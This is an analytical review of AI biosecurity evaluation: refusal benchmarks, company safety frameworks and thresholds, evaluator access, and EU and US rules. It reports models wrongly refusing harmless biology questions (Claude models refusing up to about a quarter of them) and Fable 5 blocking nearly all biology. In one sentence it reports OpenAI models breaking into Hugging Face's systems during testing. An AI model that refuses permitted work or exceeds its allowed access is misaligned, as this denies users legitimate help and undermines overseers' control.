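Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers and found that they refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of dangerous and dual-use prompts. Anthropic's larger models had the highest refusal rates, with eight of them above 90%, but its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%. The researchers attributed the difference to Anthropic concentrating its protections on its most capable models. That is a sensible priority if the smaller models are less able to help with misuse.

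No open-weight model refused even half of these prompts. The best was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 47.1%.

Most of the 52 models also shared a weakness, answering every prompt on the same topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name. Among the four models that refused the most prompts, this topic accounted for 42–45% of the prompts they wrongly answered. A developer that compared its model only with rival models would have seen nothing unusual in these answers.

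A refusal also protects less if some other model will answer. The least cautious model answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability, and concludes that even the best closed safeguards offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available.

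The data don't fully support that conclusion, because BioTIER records whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is correct or useful. A weak model that answers every question may be less helpful than a strong one that answers only a tenth of them. Safeguards on the newest models also limit access to capabilities that only those models have, even if that advantage lasts only a few months.

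The scores also change over time. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models on July 2, 2026, some weeks after the first run. The refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20. It hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.8. The model names users saw stayed the same throughout. SecureBio takes the shifts as evidence that developers keep adjusting the filters around their models. Pre-release tests of safeguards therefore need to be repeated, because their results can go out of date even when no new model is released.

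Almost all of Gemini's refusals in July came from filters outside the model, whereas none did in May. As with GPT-6.2 Astra, a higher score for the whole system does not show what the model would do if those filters failed.

BioTIER also leaves out much of what a determined person would try, including follow-up questions, other languages and attempts to get round the safeguards. A high score shows that a model refuses people who simply ask, but not whether it would keep refusing someone who tried for months.

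### The cost of refusing harmless questions

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the models best at refusing dangerous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refusal score, answered 76.3% of the harmless prompts, so it wrongly refused about 34 of the 144. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and other well-protected Claude models answered between 86% and 90%.

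Small error rates matter here because nearly everyone who asks about biology has a good reason. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a model refuses 96% of those and 2% of the rest. It would refuse 96 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its refusals would go to legitimate users.

In ordinary use, the strictest models probably wrongly refuse requests much less often than BioTIER suggests. Ten of its 24 harmless topics lie close to the boundary, and Marshall and colleagues found that these models' mistakes clustered there. The models still answered questions about biology in general.

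In another respect, BioTIER may understate how much refusals hinder legitimate research. It counts a refusal of any of the 149 dual-use prompts as correct, on the assumption that an ordinary user is asking. A virologist who asks one of those questions for a legitimate project gets the same refusal. Marshall and colleagues would give verified scientists access to this material, but they acknowledge that people can share or fake credentials and that checking someone's identity does not establish their intent.

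Developers have to give up less usefulness for safety than the Claude results alone suggest. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by 28 points, its answers to harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. But Gemini still refused far fewer dangerous prompts than the Claude models did, and the last twenty points may require a greater loss of usefulness.

### Access on the developer's terms

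SecureBio's 18 days look fairly generous by current standards. Some testers say they now get days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Researchers often share one access point with other testers, which limits how many requests they can send, and larger tests cost more and more to run.

A limit on requests can undo the benefit of having several versions of a model to test. At a hypothetical 1,000 requests a day, one full run of BioTIER would take more than five days, and running it on all six versions of GPT-6.2 Astra would take over a month. Testers then have to drop some versions or repeat each prompt fewer times, which makes occasional failures easy to miss. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, but hiring does not solve this problem because the developer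 still decides when access begins and how much testers get.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, traces these problems to a single cause, which is that companies give evaluators access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", Chan told Axios. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model. SecureBio did publish an unflattering finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI had already fixed the problem, which must have made the finding easier to publish. It would be harder for an evaluator to publish a serious problem that the developer had declined to fix. Mandatory audits, which a few governments have begun to require, would make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill.

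Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should start earlier, during training, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm inside the company before release. In a recent example from Axios, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during safety testing.

That argument is about models acting by themselves. For misuse by people, starting earlier would mainly give more time to run longer capability tests and fix the problems they find. A test near release would still be necessary. The refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra changed completely between two versions supplied eleven days apart, so a tester who had stopped after the first would have described a model that OpenAI never released.

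### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators can tell readers how much time they had, even though they cannot make a company give them more. The AI Evaluator Forum has drawn up a standard, AEF-1, for how independent assessors should work and what they should disclose. SecureBio, a member of the Forum, helped write the standard and included a review of its own work against it in the full report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

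SecureBio says it applies the standard by asking for versions of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, and for versions without filters or safety training. It reports which versions it had for each test and for how long. If it thinks the access was too limited to judge some risk, it says so publicly. It keeps control of the analysis and the writing, although the developer sees the report first and can point out confidential business information.

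An independent assessor may still take money from the company whose model it tests. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and charges others nothing. It discloses which companies pay, and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Several AI firms also helped pay to develop BioTIER, which ranks AI firms' models, yet the paper on BioTIER declares no conflict of interest. The paper names this funding and states that the funders had no part in choosing the prompts or analysing the results. Disclosure reduces the risk that funding influences an assessment but does not remove it, because a company that pays for tests can still stop paying.

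A related standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out what a developer's report on a model should tell readers about its chemical and biological tests, including how the results informed the developer's decisions. People from SecureBio and METR helped write it. Reports often lack this detail when a developer arranges outside testing and reports it itself. The public got only the two-sentence verdict that Turner quotes from the exercise in which two pandemic experts looked for new threats, so readers cannot judge how hard the experts tried.

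Both standards are voluntary, and SecureBio checks its own compliance with AEF-1. Disclosure may also come too late to affect a release. SecureBio published its account of GPT-6.2 Astra on December 2, fifteen days after the model's public release.

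## How developers decide on partial evidence

A developer has to decide whether to release a model while some tests are unfinished and others are impossible. The largest companies have written rules for this decision, usually called frontier safety frameworks. A framework sets out which safeguards go with which test results, so staff don't have to argue about this from scratch for every model.

### From a threat model to a release

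Staff and outside experts first turn a threat model into a capability threshold. Testers begin with cheap tests such as question sets. If a model does badly on these despite a proper effort to draw out its abilities, the company concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it with ordinary protections. If the model does well, testers move on to agent tasks, questioning by experts and trials with people. If doubt remains, the company either adds the safeguards that the threshold requires or holds the model back.

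Running the cheap tests first saves money, but the mistakes at each stage add up. In a hypothetical example, if the cheap tests wrongly cleared 5 of 100 dangerous models and later trials wrongly cleared a fifth of the other 95, a developer would release 24 of the 100 without extra safeguards.

Leading models now score near the top on the inexpensive question sets, so these tests can rarely show that a leading model is below the lower thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore assume that a new flagship model is past the lower threshold, keep the safeguards on, and put more of their effort into testing for the next threshold, instead of running a large trial before every release.

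Doubt can be a good enough reason for safeguards. Let p be the probability that a model gives dangerous help, H the harm that would follow, r the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the useful work they block. The safeguards are worth having when

p × r × H > C, or p > C / (rH)

If misuse would cause 1,000 units of harm, and safeguards costing 10 units would prevent 80% of it, a company should add them once the probability of the harm without safeguards exceeds 1.25%. Companies describe their thresholds in words and don't state a probability, so outsiders cannot tell how much doubt is enough for a company to add safeguards.

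### Where four companies draw the line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each have two biological thresholds. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, summarises Anthropic's thresholds. Meta summarises its own in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with "basic technical backgrounds" in making and using known weapons | CB-2: replacing expert researchers or meaningfully accelerating them |
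| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Critical: help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without people |
| Meta | CB1: spread of "medium-impact" weapons to people with low or moderate skill | CB2: spread of "high-impact" biological weapons to highly skilled people |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework describes actors by their resources instead of their skill. Its threshold covers models that give low- to medium-resourced actors enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. A biologist with little money would fall under this threshold, but not under one written for novices.

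The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI's April 2025 framework measures help against the tools available in 2021, whereas Meta compared Code World Model with open models that people could already download. If an open model already gives dangerous help, a new model that gives the same help adds nothing by Meta's method, but OpenAI's method would still count all of it.

Meta's comparison is reasonable for a single release, since withholding one model achieves little if equally capable ones are available. But the baseline can rise gradually over many releases. If companies accept a score two points above the existing models as "comparable", ten releases could raise the baseline by 20 points without any single release appearing to add risk.

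### Acting on doubt in 2025

Anthropic had been able to rule out that any of its models before Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had reached the company's lower threshold. Its *System card* (2025) covers the ten kinds of biological evaluation that Anthropic ran on Opus 4. In the trial in which people wrote plans, participants with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the score of those with only the internet. The level of concern was a fivefold difference.

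Anthropic decided that Opus 4 was too close to the threshold, so it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers aimed at biological and other weapons and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. It said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that could research a subject, operate a web browser and run code. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated July 17, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would treat the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and activate the safeguards for that level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

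Previously, a company released a model with ordinary protections if its tests found no serious danger. In these decisions, Anthropic and OpenAI added protections because their tests could not rule one out. By the formula above, this makes sense for a harm as large as a pandemic, even if the danger is fairly unlikely. The decisions were also easier because both companies had safeguards ready. Without them, the companies would have had to delay the product in response to the same doubt.

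The doubt has since grown. According to *Behold Mythos!*, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that the company's assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, which it defined as capabilities the person could not find anywhere else.

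### The higher thresholds

Anthropic has also become less sure that its models are below the CB-2 threshold. It concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this a much less clear judgement than before. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

The November 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, did not trigger CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from Anthropic's system card. Participants used the model for a research task on viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, so doing the work in 16 hours with the model was about 7.5 times as fast.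 But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

The model looks close to a threshold for accelerating experts on the first of these results, but far from it on the second. Anthropic seems right to give more weight to feasibility, because saving two weeks on an unworkable plan is of little use to an attacker. The 15-day figure is also only an estimate. But low feasibility scores are less reassuring when the user is a specialist, who could rely on the model for literature search and data analysis, which it did well, and supply the missing judgement.

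Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and Mowshowitz doubts that this method would warn of a sudden jump. This is a serious weakness, because if nobody has said beforehand which result would be too high, it is easy to find reasons to accept the latest one.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one section for tests that bear on the High level, one for tests that bear on Critical, and one for tests that are only informational. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying that it tries to measure scientific creativity because an inventive model could open up routes to harm that are hard to anticipate.

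OpenAI's outside experts thought GPT-6.2 Astra was poor at combining known concepts in new ways, and Anthropic found its own model was a poor judge of novelty. The two similar findings are more convincing together than either one is alone, though they describe only what the models did in particular exercises.

### Fixing the rule in advance

A developer can avoid the problem Mowshowitz describes by choosing the triggering result before it collects any data. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The team, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested a frontier model before its release.

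The researchers first defined the user, who for biology was someone who had passed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but had not completed a degree in the field. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, about 140 of them in biology. Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional scenario, and nobody carried out any of the plans.

One group had only the internet, and another had the model from the start. A third group wrote a plan using the internet and revised it with the model on a second day. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

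The model gave "material uplift" if it raised at least one score by 10% or more of that score's range in both the writing and the revising comparisons. Both rises also had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many scores at once.

The model did not meet this rule in biology. On a separate criterion, experts rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as expert-level or better, above the 10% threshold the researchers had set. All four fields exceeded that threshold, so it did not help distinguish the dangerous fields.

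Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The developer added training examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. When testers applied the same rule to the new version, it no longer exceeded the thresholds. Few published evaluations cover the full sequence from a preset rule to a fix and a retest.

The rule's drawback is that it requires strong proof of danger. If the two comparisons were independent and each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Correcting for the many scores tested lowers that chance further. A model could therefore give real uplift in biology and still pass. A developer that relied on this rule alone would add safeguards only after demonstrating uplift, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI added them in 2025 because they couldn't exclude it.

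A more cautious developer could use the same trial to calculate the range of uplift consistent with the data, and release the model without extra safeguards only if the top of that range was below the line. Small trials produce wide ranges, so this rule would give the developer a reason to run larger ones, whereas under the existing rule a small trial makes a pass more likely.

### Opening access by degrees

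A company that decides a model needs safeguards can still choose who gets access and for which tasks. Anthropic split its June 2026 model into two versions. It gave Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners, and released Fable 5, with extra blocks on high-risk subjects, to everyone.

At first Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests. When a classifier detected one, the system sent it to a less capable model. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, including for users who had no interest in biology.

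Over the next several weeks, staff rewrote the list of what the classifier should allow and block, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. The August version reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People could now get help from Fable 5 with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

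Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a quick backlash from AI researchers after the launch. They had a point, since Anthropic was promoting the model's abilities in drug discovery while keeping most biologists from using them. Anthropic's own examples show why a finer filter is hard to build. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

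The size of the August reduction suggests that most of the original blocks prevented little harm. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement did not include a miss rate, so outsiders can see how the change helped users but cannot tell how much, if at all, it reduced safety.

The blocks also withhold less than they seem to, because rerouted requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats as a CB-1 model too. That model needs its own safeguards to keep it from helping people who have basic training. Rerouting mainly keeps users from the newest model's extra ability, which matters most if the attacker is already skilled.

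Professional biologists can apply for vetted access. Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos through its Life Sciences Verification Program (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI offers similar access to GPT-Rosalind-6, its life-science model. Vetted access addresses the complaint about blocked research better than loosening the filters for everyone would, though it probably favours large institutions that can easily prove who they are.

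### What developers have seen in use

Monitoring after release can reveal uses that testers did not think of. The best public evidence is Anthropic's disclosure in September 2026 of five cases of potential misuse that it had disrupted. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the users included several scientists and state-backed research groups. The headline overstates the evidence, because the article describes help with "potentially dangerous biological research", and at least two of the cases involved a recognised but contested kind of science.

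Companies wrote their lower thresholds for novices, which these users were not. Five cases are too few to say whether novices or trained people are the greater danger, and a trained person's requests may be easier to recognise as serious. But scientists at established institutions are the people most likely to pass an identity check, so vetted access has to include continued monitoring of approved users.

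The number of detected cases is also a minimum. If monitoring catches half of all serious attempts, five detected cases imply about ten in total, and if it catches one in 20, they imply about 100. Nobody outside Anthropic can estimate the detection rate, and Anthropic would find it hard to count the attempts it missed. The disclosure shows that people try to use these models for worrying work and that monitoring sometimes detects it, but it can't show that the safeguards are adequate.

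Anthropic has since paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026, three weeks after the launch of Fable 5.2, which remained available. Holding a model back because the safeguards are not ready is the last option in a safety framework. The pause covers general release, so it doesn't by itself prevent Anthropic from giving new models to staff or vetted partners.

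### Models that nobody can recall

None of these arrangements works for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot control or recall the copies that people download. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on tests done before release.

For example, Meta compared Code World Model, a model for writing and reasoning about computer code, with the open models Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. Code World Model consistently scored at or below their level on the biological and chemical tests. Meta put it in the "moderate" risk category, concluded that it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe, and published the weights.

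Meta disclosed gaps in its testing. The biological tests covered knowledge and experimental design, but not every ability that could help in real use. Meta ran no tests with images, and none with texts too long for the model to process at once. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, it also did not retrain the model to remove refusals or add harmful skills. Meta explained that it had assumed a malicious user who was not an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to explore such tests in future.

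That assumption is weak for models with open weights. One skilled person can retrain a model and put the new version online, and the people who download it don't need that skill. Code World Model has 32 billion parameters compared with 480 billion for Qwen3-Coder, so retraining Code World Model would probably be much cheaper.

Meta's conclusion may still be right despite the omission. Meta also tested the other three models without retraining, so the comparison holds if all four would gain about equally from it. A model that starts out level with the other three and is built mainly for code is also unlikely to create new biological danger. But Meta could have tested the effect of retraining before release, while it could still act on the result.

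### Companies as their own judges

The company that profits from a release usually sets the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results, and it can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and the company made its decision on Mythos 5.1 the following month. There can be good reasons for such a change, since early definitions often turn out to be hard to test. But readers then have to separate changes in the models from changes in the wording to tell whether models are getting closer to the threshold.

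MCNAIR asks for third-party tests and independent risk assessments. It also says that, to its knowledge, Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since releasing Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic released several more capable models between then and the review. Anthropic's exercises with people partly make up for the lack of new automated tests, but they are small and slow to repeat.

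Mowshowitz thinks decisions near a threshold come down to "vibes", meaning that staff collect a lot of data and then go by their overall impression. Mowshowitz also thinks most of these decisions have been good. The record since 2025 gives some support to both views, and companies have not always interpreted doubt in their own favour. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology in its best public model and later paused new general releases, presumably losing customers both times. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported a weakness in its refusals.

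They are also the easier cases, because a company can add a filter and still sell the product. Crossing a higher threshold could mean keeping a finished model off the market for months while competitors release theirs, and the evidence would probably be as ambiguous as it was for Mythos 5.2. Independent assessors would have less reason to hope for a particular result, but they would still need the company, or someone else, to decide what score is too high. Even laws that require a framework mostly let the developer set the thresholds.

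## What governments ask for

No government requires developers to test a model for every possible use. Laws and agreements narrow the task by specifying which models are covered, which harms developers must consider, and who checks the work and when. They give much less detail on how to run a biological test or what result would indicate too much risk.

### The EU AI Act

Among general-purpose models, the European Union's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. It presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that provide these models must assess and reduce biological risks. ASIS International's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* quotes one of the concerns behind the rules, "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons".

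The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives companies one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it accept that they should keep assessing and reducing systemic risks, so testing continues after release. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign can comply in another way, which the Commission then judges with the Code in mind.

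The Act and the Code leave companies a lot of discretion over biological tests. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in October 2026, describes three problems this causes.

First, companies use different methods, baselines and formats, so regulators struggle to compare their results. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial with Claude Opus 4, for example, the ratio between the two groups' scores was half the company's level of concern. But the gap between the scores was about 38 percentage points, which on size alone is nearly four times the 10% threshold that Gupta and colleagues set for another model.

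Companies have also focused on testing the version of a model that ordinary customers get, and have tested versions for vetted users less consistently. Biologists whom Anthropic approves for Mythos use a model with fewer restrictions than the public one. A regulator learns little about the risk from these users by reading tests of the public version.

The EU AI Office knows little about how companies monitor for biological misuse or what they do when they find it. The public knows about Anthropic's five disrupted cases because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

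GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five. Companies would:

- test the versions they offer to vetted users
- report uplift in a standard format
- report how well their safeguards work against biological misuse
- set up procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting incidents after release
- name in advance the response that goes with each capability threshold

The last of these resembles the if-then framework that Lee and other RAND researchers propose for biological tools. The standard format is probably the easiest to adopt, because it requires no new tests. With each group's size and average score, a regulator could calculate both Anthropic's ratio and the difference that Gupta and colleagues used.

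Reporting on safeguards will be harder. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. Some of the October recommendations also depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

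Many biological design models may fall outside the Act altogether. Its criteria for identifying systemic risk mention models that work with biological sequences, so the drafters evidently had them in mind. But the Commission's later guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that is trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, images or video. A model that produces only protein sequences could fail the output requirement however capable it is. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law for Now* calls this a contradiction between the Act's aims and the guidelines.

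*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a large protein model of this kind. It finds the Act's wording ambiguous and argues that the duties should apply. ESM3's developers voluntarily ran a safety comparison. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the US government, a version trained without certain data on viruses made worse predictions about viral proteins but was not unduly worse on other proteins. If the Act does not cover such models, it does not require the next developer to run even this comparison.

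### Three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to companies that train frontier models, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because a developer is covered if it has users in any of these states. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is far more than any biology-specific training run in Epoch AI's survey used, so the California law does not cover specialised biological models.

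Developers have to assess "catastrophic risk", which Illinois defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model contributes in one of a few ways. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that one of these is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Expert-level" describes the assistance rather than the person receiving it, so the phrase covers help given to either a novice or a trained scientist.

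The definition sets no probability threshold for a "foreseeable and material" risk. Suppose one model creates a 1-in-10 chance of 60 deaths, and another creates a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is 6 for the first and 10 for the second. Most people would call the first risk material, but a company could plausibly dismiss the second.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
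|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition | More than 50 | 50 or 100 (accounts differ) | More than 50 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions virtually identical. New York amended its law before it took effect, which may explain the disagreement, but the difference hardly matters for pandemics.

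None of the three laws prescribes a biological test. Under the approach described in WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it measures capabilities and the chance of catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. The Illinois legislature heard that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could give meaningful help with a biological weapon. In their documents, the companies often say only that they could not rule out such help.

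Illinois requires developers to disclose more than a framework. A large developer's transparency report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. These summaries are useful for assessing biological risk because staff may work with versions that have no safeguards, often before the model's public release.

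The most ambitious part of the law is the yearly audit, in which an independent auditor will check whether the company has met the law's requirements for its framework. That should expose a company that promised a test and never ran it. But a company that sets a lax threshold for biological help, publishes it and follows it could presumably pass.

A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of releases. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so an auditor who visited once that year would mostly have reviewed decisions about models already in use. The audit could still improve the next decision, especially if the company expects somebody to read its records.

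There may not be enough qualified auditors by 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay as about a year and a half to build the expertise. It also notes that only state attorneys general can enforce these laws, so members of the public cannot sue under them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Later accounts list SpaceX instead of xAI, its AI business. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

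The accord had no dates until December. The companies have now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

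None of these commitments mentions biology. An auditor could look at biological tests if a company's own standards include them, but the six companies' standards could all differ. Still, the auditors should be in place a year before Illinois requires them, so the accord may provide some of the experience the state's auditors will need.

### Government testers

Two government institutes test leading models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up within its standards agency, NIST, after a 2023 executive order. CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI first reached agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*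 (2026).

Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* describes these agreements as covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and military misuse. A taskforce brings in evaluators from several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has CAISI lead testing of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI to decide which outcomes would be worst, with pandemics at the top, then identify the abilities that could lead to them, and then write tests.

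The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release by agreement with their developers, sometimes with safeguards switched off.

In late 2024 both institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which covered biological abilities. The American institute used LAB-Bench, the public question set, so its biology testing did not depend on government secrets. The UK institute reported in 2025 that leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Detailed results on biology are harder to publish than those on hacking, because a flaw in software can be repaired after someone reports it.

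Classified knowledge should let these institutes run better tests than anyone else. Governments hold records of past state weapons programmes and intelligence about current ones. A tester with clearance could learn from these which stages of the work trained people failed at, then check whether a model helps with those stages. Outside evaluators have to ask experts what the obstacles are, and the forecasts for Active Site's trial show how wrong experts can be about that. Governments can also authorise tests that might expose a private researcher to prosecution.

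But outsiders can't check a classified result. If CAISI tells a company that its model is safe enough, other scientists cannot see which questions the testers asked or how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities.

So far the most formal American process of this kind leaves biology out. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, asks companies to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A classified test determines which models qualify, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that it measures cyber capabilities. A model dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. Leading general-purpose models are usually good at both,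 so the gap matters more for specialised biological systems.

Little is known about the rest of the process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose access to American models and be unable to give a second official opinion on them.

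The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for funding. The proposal concerns cyber tests, but the same arrangement would suit biology, where outsiders can see even less.

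### Testing what the government buys

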